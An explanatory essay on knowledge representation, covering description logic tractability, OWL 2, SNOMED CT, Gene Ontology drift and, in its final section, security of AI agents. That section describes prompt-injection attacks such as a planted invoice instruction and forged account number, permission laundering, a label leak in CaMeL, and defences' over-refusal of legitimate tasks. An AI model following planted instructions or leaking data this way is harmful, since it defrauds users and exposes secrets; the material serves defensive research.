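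How much a construct seems to add is a poor guide to how much harder it makes reasoning. Brachman and Levesque extended FL⁻ with both "at least n" and chains of relations, enough to define a person with at least two grandchildren, and subsumption stayed tractable. But Borgida and Patel-Schneider note in *A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic* that adding equalities between chains of relations makes subsumption undecidable, so no method can always give an answer. Specialists have misjudged this too. KANDOR, a small language, had a polynomial-time reasoner that was thought to be complete. Several years passed before Bernhard Nebel showed that the reasoner missed some inferences and that the full problem was intractable.

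*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) argues that the difficulty comes less from what an expressive language lets people state than from "what can be left unsaid". A database can record that Bill is Sue's parent. In first-order logic, someone can also record that Bill or George is her parent without settling which, and a reasoner may then have to work through both possibilities. If a language forces people to be specific, answering a question can be as simple as looking up the answer or counting.

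### OWL 2 and its profiles

In 2004, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, adopted a description logic as the basis of its Web Ontology Language, OWL. OWL 2 followed in 2009. It has one large description logic language, OWL 2 DL, and three restricted versions called profiles. The standard lists what each profile forbids and how hard reasoning is in the worst case, so that ontology builders can decide how much expressiveness to give up for easier reasoning.

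| Language | Main things it forbids | Worst case for subsumption | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | A few combinations, such as counting over a transitive relation | N2EXPTIME-complete (at least doubly exponential time) | Detailed definitions of any kind |
| OWL 2 EL | "Not", "or", "only", counting, inverse relations | Polynomial time | Very large sets of definitions |
| OWL 2 QL | "Or", "only", counting, chains of relations, most compound conditions for membership | NLOGSPACE-complete (no harder than polynomial time) | Querying large databases |
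| OWL 2 RL | "Or" in conclusions, most counting, inferring that some unnamed thing exists | Polynomial time | Running as a set of if-then rules |

Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. These are worst cases, and reasoners for OWL 2 DL handle many real ontologies well, but it is hard to predict which new definition will make reasoning slow.

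The profiles differ in how much of the definition of viral pneumonia they can express. EL can express all of it. QL can express that every viral pneumonia is a pneumonia caused by some virus, but a reasoner can't use those conditions to recognise a case. RL can express only the converse, that a pneumonia caused by a virus is a viral pneumonia. Its rules can label a case once somebody has recorded the virus, but they can't infer from the label that there was one.

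EL also allows the kind of condition that FL⁻ had to drop. In Brachman and Levesque's notation, "has at least one virus as a cause" would be `(SOME (RESTR causativeAgent virus))`. EL can include this and remain tractable because it omits `ALL`. The puzzle about rich friends needs both constructs, so neither language can express it.

### SNOMED CT and the absent cough

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology, a catalogue of more than 350,000 concepts that hospitals use to code patients' records. Most of its definitions, like the one for viral pneumonia, use "and" to join a broader class to conditions such as a site in the body, a cause or a type of damage. Doctors seldom need "only" or "or" to define a disease this way, so EL's restrictions rule out relatively little. Speed is essential because 350,000 concepts form more than 120 billion ordered pairs in which one might subsume the other. An EL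 reasoner can derive the whole hierarchy in one polynomial-time computation.

But medical records also have to state what a patient does not have, and EL has no "not". SNOMED CT deals with this by treating an absence as a kind of situation. In simplified form, leaving out the time and the person concerned, "no cough" looks like this:

```
NoCough ≡ Situation ⊓ ∃associatedFinding.Cough
                    ⊓ ∃findingContext.KnownAbsent
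```

In words, this is a situation that is about a cough and has the context "known absent". A clinician reads that as a negation, but the reasoner treats `KnownAbsent` like any other class, so renaming it `Purple` would not change any inferences.

This can reverse the hierarchy. Suppose someone defines "no dry cough" in the same way. A dry cough is a cough, so the reasoner places "no dry cough" under "no cough", just as it placed influenza pneumonia under viral pneumonia. But "no cough" belongs under "no dry cough", because a patient with no cough has no dry cough, while a patient with no dry cough may well have a wet one. A researcher who searches for patients without a cough and includes everything filed below that term will get some patients who are coughing.

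In OWL 2 DL, an ontology could use negation to define patients without a cough, and the reasoner would order the classes correctly. In EL, the software that searches the records has to reverse the hierarchy for absences, and the programmer has to know to do that. EL does let people declare that two classes share no members, which could expose some contradictory records but would not reverse the hierarchy.

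SNOMED CT's approach has one advantage over simple negation. A term like "known absent" is worth having in any language because it distinguishes a cough that somebody checked for and didn't find from one that the record doesn't mention.

### Doyle and Patil's objection

Doyle and Patil predicted this sort of problem in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991). They had worked with NIKL, a description language with restrictions like those Brachman and Levesque recommended, and argued that such languages push important meaning into places where the reasoner can't use it.

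One of their examples is high blood pressure. Doctors call it secondary hypertension if it has one of several known causes, such as kidney disease or a drug, and essential hypertension otherwise:

```
EssentialHypertension ≡ Hypertension ⊓ ¬SecondaryHypertension
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". If researchers discover another cause and add it to the list, some patients will move from one class to the other, though both names stay the same. NIKL had no "not" for writing definitions and no "or" for listing the causes, so the user had to enter essential hypertension as an undefined term. A reasoner can't recognise members of an undefined class from their description, so someone has to classify them by hand.

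When a team rewrote ABEL, a program for diagnosing disorders of the body's acids and salts, in NIKL, most of its concepts were left undefined, and the reasoner could classify fewer than a third of them. Some of the concepts had definitions that NIKL could not express. Others were natural kinds, like "cat", which nobody can define completely in any language. Doyle and Patil don't report how many concepts were in each group, so it is unclear how much a richer language would have helped.

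Their best evidence concerns two programs that had worked together. ABEL and XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis, originally used the same notion of causality and were similar enough to share software, including the part that wrote explanations in English. NIKL could not express much of what the programs needed, so the people who translated each one invented their own way of storing it outside the language, and the translated versions were no longer compatible.

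Doyle and Patil recommended a fully expressive language with a reasoner that may miss some inferences. They objected to judging a system by its worst case, since most applications can tolerate an occasional late or missing answer. NIKL's reasoner needed exponential time in the worst case but was fast in practice, partly because so many of its terms were undefined. They also suggested limiting dangerous constructs instead of banning them, for example by allowing only a few short uses of "or".

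### The case for small languages

Levesque and Brachman had already explained why they cared about the worst case, using the example of a robot that needs to know whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, before it can act. If the robot has to wait for a reasoner to answer, one logically difficult question can leave it stuck. They considered stopping the reasoner after a fixed time, but then nobody could specify in advance which answers it would find. Doyle and Patil replied that the robot should be able to interrupt the reasoner. This keeps the robot from getting stuck, but still doesn't let anyone specify in advance which answers the reasoner will find.

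Borgida and Patel-Schneider make that second point against Doyle and Patil by name. Users need to know which inferences a reasoner misses before they can build anything dependable on it. The reasoner for Borgida and Patel-Schneider's own language, CLASSIC, missed some inferences about individuals, so they slightly changed the official meaning of the language so that the reasoner found everything that followed under the new meaning. Users then had an exact account of what it would and would not infer.

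Other defenders conceded a good deal. *Living with CLASSIC* (Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues, 1991) lists the jobs for which CLASSIC is unsuitable, including any that constantly need negation, and describes tricks for getting round its limits. To define a wine that is not sweet, a user can list the other values, dry and off-dry. This works because the example has only three sugar values. Similarly, a user can define a non-Chardonnay wine as one made from Semillon if those are the only two grapes in the system. If somebody later adds Riesling, the unchanged definition becomes wrong.

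A more powerful trick is to put a test written in the programming language Lisp inside a definition. CLASSIC can run a test for whether a particular picnic basket contains at least two white wines, but it can't analyze the test's code, so it can't infer that any basket with three full-bodied white wines must pass. Such tests restore expressiveness just as an `execute` primitive does in an agent's list of actions, and in both cases the checker can't analyze what the added code means. Brachman and colleagues advise using these tricks sparingly and suggest that anyone who needs a lot of them may need a different system. This is sensible advice, but in giving it they come close to conceding Doyle and Patil's claim that these languages were not general-purpose.

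The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Levesque and Brachman write that there is no single best language, and Doyle and Patil conclude that no language can be both expressive enough and fast enough for every application. Doyle and Patil were right that restricting a language doesn't remove the need to express what the restriction excludes. The reversed hierarchy for absent findings supports this point in a terminology far larger than anything they had tested.

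They were less convincing about the remedy, because some of their complaints could be solved with less computation than full expressiveness requires. They wanted a reasoner to treat a disease of a part as a disease of the whole, so that a disease of the nephrons, which are parts of the kidney, would count as a kidney disease. EL can express this with a chain of relations. They also complained that reasoners didn't use ordinary facts, so a disease with a known treatment would not appear under "treatable disease" unless its definition mentioned one. In EL, adding the fact that the disease has a treatment is enough. Both additions keep reasoning polynomial, though EL still lacks negation and a full "or".

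For the rest, the choice of language depends on how much harm a missed inference would do. A librarian can tolerate a search that misses a few documents. A hospital that uses a reasoner to check whether a new drug is unsafe for a patient can treat "no conflict found" as "safe" only if the reasoner is complete for the language of the hospital's rules. The hospital could use a richer language and refer every unresolved case to a pharmacist, but only if the reasoner reported when it had stopped without an answer.

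## The Gene Ontology: definitions that change under fixed names

Even a reasoner that finds everything that follows from a set of definitions can give a different answer next year if somebody edits the definitions. Biologists have long had this problem with the Gene Ontology (GO), a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues (2025) recount in *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* that the major databases used to have their own words for gene function, usually in unstructured lists. The teams behind three of these databases, covering fruit flies, mice and yeast, started GO around 1998.

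GO's editors follow written rules about changes, give every term a permanent identifier and archive old releases. If definitions drift despite these practices, they probably drift more in vocabularies that are maintained less carefully.

### Terms and annotations

GO has terms for what a gene's product does at the molecular level, where in the cell it does it, and which larger process it contributes to. This is a shortened record for apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction of a cell, based on copies in two plant databases, Sol Genomics Network's *GO:0006915 'apoptotic process'* and Planteome's *apoptotic process*:

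```
ID:             GO:0006915
Name:           apoptotic process
Definition:     programmed cell death that starts with a signal
                and ends when the cell has died
Synonyms:       apoptosis, induction of apoptosis, cell suicide, ...
Alternate IDs:  GO:0006917, GO:0008632
```

The alternate IDs belonged to terms that the editors merged into this one. According to Gene Ontology's overview, editors merge terms when their meanings are identical.

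An annotation is a separate record that a gene's product fits a term, with the evidence for it. Curators write some annotations after reading research papers, but programs generate most. A gene annotated with a specific term also counts under the more general terms above it, much as influenza pneumonia counts as viral pneumonia.

Curators can describe only what GO has terms for, so they often ask for new ones. A 2011 project increased the number of heart development terms from 12 to 280. Some term names were whole phrases, such as "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus". GO's editors now prefer to link simpler annotations into models of a process, and they have retired many of these compound terms. When people can't combine the terms of a fixed vocabulary, they tend to add the combinations as new terms.

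### When a new meaning needs a new identifier

The Gene Ontology (GO) attaches each identifier to a definition, not to a name. Its *Guidelines for GO textual definitions* explain this with an imaginary term, "mouse", meaning a small furry mammal. Editors can rename the term *Mus musculus* and keep its ID. But if they decide that "mouse" should mean a piece of computer equipment, they have to retire the old term and give the new meaning a new ID.

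The OBO Foundry, which sets common standards for biomedical ontologies, has a similar rule, *Stability of Term Meaning (principle 19)*, which became official recently (OBO Foundry, 2025). To retire a term, editors mark it obsolete and remove its links to other terms, but they keep its ID and definition so that people can look up what old records meant. They should also name an exact replacement or, if there isn't one, suggest terms to consider. Software can substitute an exact replacement automatically, but a person has to choose among suggested terms.

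GO's editors sometimes retire a term because the thing it describes turns out not to exist. They retired all seven terms about interleukin-14, a supposed signalling protein, because an erratum had shown that the original identification was wrong (*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023*).

Most changes are harder to classify than the imaginary mouse example. Principle 19 requires a new ID only if an edit would "substantially" change what the term refers to, and each ontology's developers decide what counts as substantial. Under GO's guidelines, editors should retire a term only when a new definition would make existing uses incorrect, because retiring it disrupts annotations, other ontologies and published analyses. By that test, narrowing a definition can justify retiring the term, because it can make some old annotations false, whereas widening it leaves them all true.

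GO has recently narrowed a lot of definitions. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a revision of GO's metabolism terms, after which converting one chemical into another no longer counts as a biological process by itself. As a result, the editors retired some terms, including "DNA methylation on cytosine", and moved many of that term's genes to a more informative one. But wherever they narrowed a definition and kept the ID, that ID covers fewer things in the new release than in the old one.

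Over the three years to July 2025, GO added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total, leaving 39,906. It stopped merging terms in 2022. Editors now retire the redundant term and name its replacement, which makes the change easier to notice than when an old ID led to a different record.

Writing the definitions is difficult too. In tests of language models drafting new terms for GO and other ontologies, some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The GO project has since deployed an AI agent that helps research and create terms. Separate software validates the agent's changes, but a well-formed definition can still be wrong.

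### Three kinds of change in one term

In *Concept drift and how to identify it*, Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011) distinguish changes in a concept's label, its intension (the properties that define it) and its extension (the set of things it applies to). Their example is the European Union. Its label changed from "European Community", its defining properties changed as an economic community took on political and security roles, and its membership grew from 6 countries to 27.

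GO's term for apoptosis has changed in all three ways while keeping the ID GO:0006915. Participants at a June 2011 meeting on apoptosis decided to change the term's label from "apoptosis" to "apoptotic process", according to Gene Ontology's summary, and the old name became a synonym.

Participants at the same meeting decided to rewrite the definition. The current definition covers both a signalling phase and the phase in which the cell shrinks and breaks up, so a protein that only relays the signal counts as taking part in the process. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (Huntley, Sawford and colleagues, 2014) counts 54 edits to the term up to then. Most were minor, such as added synonyms, but some refined the definition as biologists learned more.

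The set of genes annotated with the term also kept changing. *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data* (Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis, 2018) traces the apoptosis annotation of ACTC1, a gene for a protein in heart muscle. Automatic methods repeatedly added and removed the annotation in 2007 and 2008. In June 2008 the gene received it again, this time reviewed by a curator, and kept it until December 2017.

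Annotations can change without a term's meaning changing. Principle 19 gives the example of "phosphoprotein", which means a protein with at least one phosphate group attached in a certain way. If a study discovers 2,000 more phosphoproteins, the term needs no new ID, because it already applied to those proteins before anyone knew about them. But software can use only the proteins that have been recorded, so its results can still change when new ones are added.

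### The same data under different releases

Biologists mostly use GO for enrichment analysis. A typical experiment produces a list of genes that are unusually active or inactive in people with some disease, and the analysis finds GO terms that are attached to more of these genes than chance would predict. If 1% of all genes have a term but 10% of the genes on the list do, the process it names may be involved in the disease.

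Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, ran this analysis on 104 lists of genes for 92 diseases, drawn from more than 23,000 human samples. They repeated it with annual releases of GO from 2004 to 2015 and compared the results with those from a March 2015 release. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of terms that two results share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 for identical results and 0 for results that share no terms.

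They then varied the ontology and the annotations separately. With recent annotations and the 2004 ontology, the median index was 0.27. With a recent ontology and old annotations, it stayed between 0.038 and 0.1 until 2010. Changes in the set of annotated genes therefore affected the results more than changes to the terms and their links did.

For example, researchers have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, a signalling protein. GO had no term for the response to interferon-gamma until March 2008, and by 2011 only 15 human genes were annotated with it. Only two of those were among the 967 genes on the influenza list. In 2012 the number of annotated genes rose to 87, and the analysis identified the response. An analysis of the same data in 2010 would have missed it.

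The Jaccard index can exaggerate the instability, however. The influenza list produced 4 significant terms with the 2004 release and 112 with the 2015 release. Even if all four had been among the 112, the index would have been only 0.036. The low score was justified here because none of the four terms related to immunity, but a result that only became more detailed would score just as low.

Jacobson and colleagues allowed for this. They analysed 2,573 published gene lists twice, once with the release closest to each list's publication date and once with the January 2018 release, and compared the two results. They also compared results from unrelated lists to see how much overlap to expect by chance. They counted a result as stable if its two versions were more alike than 95% of the unrelated pairs.

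By that standard, 53% of the lists were stable. The figure was 71% for lists up to 10 years old, 55% for those between 10 and 12 years old, and 38% for older ones. This is more encouraging than Tomczak and colleagues' finding, but the standard is lenient. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that a result could pass with a seemingly negligible Jaccard index. The average number of significant terms also rose from 21 to 110, and they doubt that all the extra terms are useful.

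Two smaller studies had reached more positive conclusions. Pitarch and colleagues report that Groß and colleagues (2012) found enrichment results surprisingly stable when they counted closely related terms as matches, and that Clarke and colleagues (2013) found that results improved over time. These findings are compatible with the larger studies. Tomczak and colleagues measured only whether results stayed the same, and results can change a great deal by improving, as they did for influenza.

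None of these studies covers the recent retirements, which Aleksander and colleagues expect to affect analyses most in the areas of biology that the editors revised most heavily.

### What release numbers miss

Aleksander and colleagues ask researchers to cite the release they used, so that others can retrieve the same terms and annotations from the archive. These citations are easy to get wrong when written by hand. Their own paper dates one of its two releases November 2025 instead of November 2022, though the archive address next to it is correct.

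Citing a release makes an analysis repeatable, even if the release is a poor choice. DAVID, a very popular enrichment tool, went nearly seven years without updating its annotations, and Jacobson and colleagues saw no major protest from its users. In 2016, Wadi and colleagues found that many other tools were also out of date. Staying on an old release prevents drift, but it also means missing later discoveries, such as the influenza genes' link to interferon-gamma.

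Comparing the definitions in two releases also misses changes in how people apply them. Since 2012, for example, GO has told curators not to use "response to stress" directly, because a paper should always identify the kind of stress, though programs may still use the term. The mix of annotations under it can therefore change even if its definition doesn't. Curators also follow separate instructions, such as Gene Ontology's *Apoptosis Curation Manual*. Aleksander and colleagues list revised guidelines among the reasons for changing or removing annotations.

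A small change elsewhere in GO can change which proteins are annotated to a term. GO used to link a certain DNA-binding activity to transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, so any protein with that activity was inferred to take part in transcription. In November 2011 the editors removed the link because the inference wasn't always true, and about 2,500 annotations to the transcription term disappeared. In April 2013 roughly 125,000 annotations disappeared because a supplier of plant data had suspended its contribution while it improved its software. It restored them three months later. A user who compared only the totals could not tell that the first drop was a correction and the second a temporary gap in the data.

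Annotations made under old and new practices can also coexist under one ID. When GO's editors clarified where autophagy, the process by which cells digest their own parts, begins and ends, they checked for proteins annotated both as taking part in it and as regulating it. About half of the proteins annotated as regulators had both annotations. *Exploring autophagy with Gene Ontology* reports that curators corrected several, but others kept both, some because the evidence was unclear and others because nobody had revised the original curator's choice. Airliner manuals have the same problem when they contain pages written under different editions of the dictionary.

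Software can catch some of these errors by checking annotations against rules. In 2010, GO began to record which terms apply only to certain species. The first check against these rules found about 1.6 million wrong annotations, which GO then corrected. The rules work like preconditions and can reject an annotation that places a fungal structure in a mouse.

### Agent actions whose software changes

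The GO studies measured statistical results, not actions, but an agent's list of primitives can drift in the same three ways. Suppose the online shop's payment supplier updates its software. If the supplier renames `refund` to `return_payment`, old calls fail and somebody notices. If it rewrites the contract so that refunds include shipping, `refund("1042", 40.00)` will pay Mrs Hale $46, but anyone who compares the old and new contracts can find the difference.

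The third kind of change appears in neither the name nor the contract. The supplier might start marking orders as paid when the bank approves the charge instead of when the money arrives. The contract would still require a paid order, but the agent could now refund money the shop had never received.

Under GO's rule about identifiers, the shop would retire `refund` and add `refund_with_shipping` instead of rewriting the contract, so an old script would stop with a message about the replacement rather than pay the wrong amount. The shop would need a stricter test than GO's for when to do this, though. Raising the limit on each refund from $100 to $500 leaves every old call working, just as widening a GO definition leaves every old annotation true. But a manager who approved the agent because no single call could lose more than $100 would no longer be protected. A change that lets a primitive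 accept more requests therefore needs a new safety review, even if every old call still works.

To detect the change in what counts as paid, the shop has to test behaviour. It could run the same inputs through each version, as Tomczak and colleagues did, using a test account and a fixed set of requests with known correct outcomes. Some of those requests should be expected to fail, such as a refund on an order whose payment is still pending. The tests will find only the kinds of change that somebody thought to test for.

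The model that selects the actions can also change. It selects which complaints get a `refund`, much as a curator decides which genes fit a term, so a new model or a reworded prompt can change those selections even if the primitive and its software stay the same. The log should therefore record the versions of the model, prompt, contract and software.

Freezing an agent's ontology keeps its written definitions fixed, but the services that carry out the actions can still change. A biologist can download GO's 2004 release and repeat an old analysis, but the shop can't issue a refund through last year's version of a payment service that its supplier has replaced. Even a perfect log would therefore only help the shop work out what went wrong.

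## Checking what passes between allowed actions: SPA and ChainCaps

A primitive can have a stable definition, do exactly what its contract specifies and still cause harm when an agent combines it with others. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry pay figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each action, but the email contains salary data that should have stayed inside the company. They call this permission laundering, because a few permitted steps let the agent send data that it may not send.

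*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications, of which 302 needed more than one tool. That share may be too high, because the study's testing software was designed to find multi-tool vulnerabilities, but reviewing each tool separately would have missed all 302.

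One remedy is to decide in advance which tools an agent may use together. In the strict version of Schneider and colleagues' system, every tool in a session must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any of them handles. On a test set of 16 tool policies, this blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser version, which only stops sensitive data from leaving the organisation, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three. The shares depend on the tools in the set, but longer chains always have at least as many restrictions as shorter ones. Checking only pairs would miss some conflicts. If one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, no zone allows all three, even though every pair shares one.

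Rules like these apply to tools regardless of the data they handle. A rule against sending email after reading a private file would keep the salaries safe, but it would also stop the agent from emailing the lunch menu. To block the salaries and allow the menu, the harness has to track the data.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and passing them on to anything made from that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version for agents, which gives data a confidentiality label (public or secret) and an integrity label (trusted or untrusted). "Untrusted" means an outsider could have written or altered the data, even if it happens to be correct.

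When a program combines data, the result gets the most restrictive label of each kind, so it is secret if any input is secret and untrusted if any input is untrusted.

| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Secret | Trusted |
| Industry figures from the web | Public | Untrusted |
| Summary of both | Secret | Untrusted |

Before each tool call, the harness compares these labels with what the tool may accept. If the tool for sending email outside the company accepts only public data, the harness blocks the summary. If the payroll tool accepts only trusted data, the agent can't use a figure from the summary to set someone's pay. The agent can still show the summary to the user.

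A confidentiality label can also be a list of people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

Data can leak without being copied. In an example from *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), an attacker gets an agent to send him the message "rich!" if a customer's balance is above some threshold. The message doesn't include the balance, but the attacker learns that it is above the threshold. The harness therefore has to label decisions as well as data, so that anything the agent does because of a secret counts as secret.

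This is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a flaw in CaMeL, a leading defence from 2025. In a simplified form of their example, a variable called `rich` starts as true, and the program changes it to false if the balance is low. CaMeL labelled the variable secret only if the program changed it. If the balance was high, the variable stayed public, and a later step could use it to decide whether to email the attacker.

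### An invoice with the wrong account number

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses an invoice to show two ways of attacking an agent that keeps information between requests. On Monday, a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice from a company, Acme, and save the details. An attacker has altered the invoice, adding an instruction to the agent and replacing Acme's account number with his own. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

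The planted instruction is an ordinary prompt injection, and it can work only if a model reads it while deciding what to do. The attacker's account number can cause harm even if the agent ignores that instruction, because the agent could do exactly what the user asked and still pay the right amount to the attacker. A typed payment primitive wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker's account number is valid.

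SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, has a separate defence against each attack. It keeps the invoice's contents away from the model that writes the plan, and labels the account number so that it can't reach the payment tool.

### How SPA handles a request

SPA uses a plan language, and it handles each request in five stages:

1. A language model, the planner, receives the user's request, a list of tools and descriptions of any stored results. On Tuesday it can see that there is a stored invoice and which fields the invoice has, but not what is in them.
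2. The planner writes one complete plan in JSON.
3. A checker confirms that the plan is well formed, for example that it never uses a variable before defining it.
4. The checker works out the labels of every value in the plan. If a tool would receive data that it may not accept, SPA rejects the whole plan before any of it has run.
5. An interpreter runs the approved plan exactly as written and stores the results with their labels.

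A plan can contain only six kinds of step.

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | Loads a stored result along with its labels |
| `tool` | Calls a tool, which is the only way to affect the outside world |
| `q-llm` | Asks a second model to read some data and fill in a fixed form |
| `display` | Shows something to the user |
| `condition` | Chooses between two branches |
| `loop` | Repeats some steps for every item in a list |

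The second model is "quarantined", which means that it has no tools and can't change the plan. In simplified form, the plan for Tuesday's payment looks like this, with the integrity labels on the right:

```
retrieve  the Acme invoice             -> invoice    untrusted
q-llm     find the account and amount  -> details    untrusted
tool      pay(details)                 REJECTED: needs trusted data
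```

The quarantined model's answer keeps the label of the invoice it came from, so an attacker can't make data trusted by having a model rewrite it. The checker uses the label that SPA stored on Monday, so it doesn't need to open the invoice.

SPA's language has no arithmetic and no user-defined functions. A condition can only compare two values or test whether a value exists, so a planner has to express "and" by putting one condition inside another. These limits make it clear from the plan's text which data each step depends on.

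They also let the checker handle loops whose length isn't known in advance. Every item has the same label as the list it came from, and no variable carries over from one round to the next, so checking the loop body once is enough. The checker examines both branches of every condition, and later steps can't use a variable set in a branch, which rules out the trick with `rich`.

If a plan fails at any stage, SPA ends the request. It doesn't explain the problem to the planner or ask for another plan, because with that feedback the planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. Results and error messages from tools never reach the planner either, since they could contain an attacker's text. The disadvantage is that an accidental mistake, such as using a field that doesn't exist, also ends the request.

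An agent with a fixed plan can't do some tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the agent finds as it works. One of their examples is a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. SPA's conditions and loops cover cases that the planner can foresee, such as paying a bill only if it is overdue. But if the list might contain any kind of task, from booking a dentist appointment to cancelling a gym membership, the planner can't write the whole plan before reading it.

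### SPA's results on AgentDojo

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures usefulness and security. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software, and attacks that plant instructions in the data the tools return. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

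Because AgentDojo normally resets the agent after each request, Girrens and Wang also made a multi-request version by splitting every task into two to five requests. For example, a user might first ask the agent to find a networking event in the calendar, then ask for the invitees' email addresses. They tested each configuration against 949 attacks whose planted instructions spelled out the tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The planner and the quarantined model were both gpt-5.4-nano, a small model.

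| | Utility, one request | Attack success, one request | Utility, several requests | Attack success, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Fixed plan and label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The remaining 0.2% is two attacks, both on travel tasks where SPA had rejected the plan, so they look like scoring errors.

The fixed plan provided nearly all of the protection. Without label checks, only 4 of the 949 attacks on the original benchmark succeeded, all on the same banking task. Three led to unauthorised transfers and one to a changed password. The label checks stopped those four attacks, but they also reduced the number of tasks SPA completed from 51 to 27 out of 97, counting each task once. The experiment didn't test an unprotected agent, so we can't tell from it how many of the attacks would have succeeded against the same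 model without a fixed plan.

AgentDojo is a poor test of the labels, so they may be more worthwhile than these numbers suggest. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking section and found that in 97 of them, the attack needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. A fixed plan defeats those attacks without any labels. Labels are meant for attacks like the false account number on the Acme invoice, and the benchmark's planted instructions provide little evidence about that kind of attack.

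The multi-request version has a similar weakness. Girrens and Wang let the planner read stored results, which should have exposed it to instructions planted during earlier requests. Without label checks, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They concluded that AgentDojo's attacks, which were not designed to lie dormant, were a weak test of this danger.

Hiding the stored results made them only slightly harder to use. When an earlier request had stored what a later one needed, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. In about a sixth to a fifth of cases, the earlier request had failed to store anything.

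### Legitimate tasks that SPA refuses

The label check stopped about 53% of runs on the original benchmark, usually because the plan would have passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. In many ordinary tasks, the user wants the agent to act on information that an outsider could have written. AgentDojo's tasks include paying a bill saved as a text file, and inviting someone called Dora to Slack using the email address on her website. The checker's only information is the label, which records where an account number came from, so it treats a genuine bill exactly like the forged Acme invoice.

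SPA rejects some plans because its labels are coarse. Each tool has a single trust requirement that covers all its arguments. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her manager. The manager's address comes from the user and only the text is untrusted, but if the email tool requires trusted data, SPA rejects the plan. Girrens and Wang suggest setting requirements for each argument and labelling individual fields. This would help with the summary but not with the bill, because the bill's account number is itself untrusted. A company could check the number against a list of known suppliers and then mark it as trusted, but SPA has no step for this.

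Other systems with strict labels have had similar drops in task completion. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed the task in 32 of 48 attempts with its policy checks off and in 18 of 48 with them on.

SPA also has an optional mode that protects the planner from malicious tool descriptions by hiding the real tools. A model invents the tools that each request seems to need, and a later stage tries to match them to real ones. About three quarters of runs failed at the matching stage, and utility was only 14.1% even without label checks. That figure includes five banking tasks in which the agent did nothing, which counted as complete because the starting state already satisfied the benchmark's test.

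### Relaxing the labels

The harness can ask the user instead of refusing. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that comparing labelled agents with unprotected ones is misleading, since commercial agents often ask for permission before consequential actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking for any approval. An earlier system by Costa and colleagues completed 50.1%, and an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. By this measure, labels make an agent more useful because they identify the actions that don't need approval.

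The comparison assumes that people approve the right requests and reject the wrong ones. A user who glances at a long email and endorses it also endorses anything an attacker has hidden at the bottom.

Garby and colleagues let the planner decide which data to endorse, but only before it has seen any outside data. On the banking tasks, one model completed 36 of 48 attempts with endorsement and 30 of 48 without it, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. When a user asks the agent to follow a document's instructions, the labels in systems of this kind don't separate the instructions the user expected from ones an attacker wrote.

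Labels also cause a problem in long sessions known as label creep. They only become more restrictive, so eventually almost everything the agent produces counts as secret and untrusted. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in teams of 5 to 20 agents without language models. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly and when only a few agents handled the sensitive tools. But some useful actions ended up with restrictive labels even when every agent had exactly the connections it needed, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

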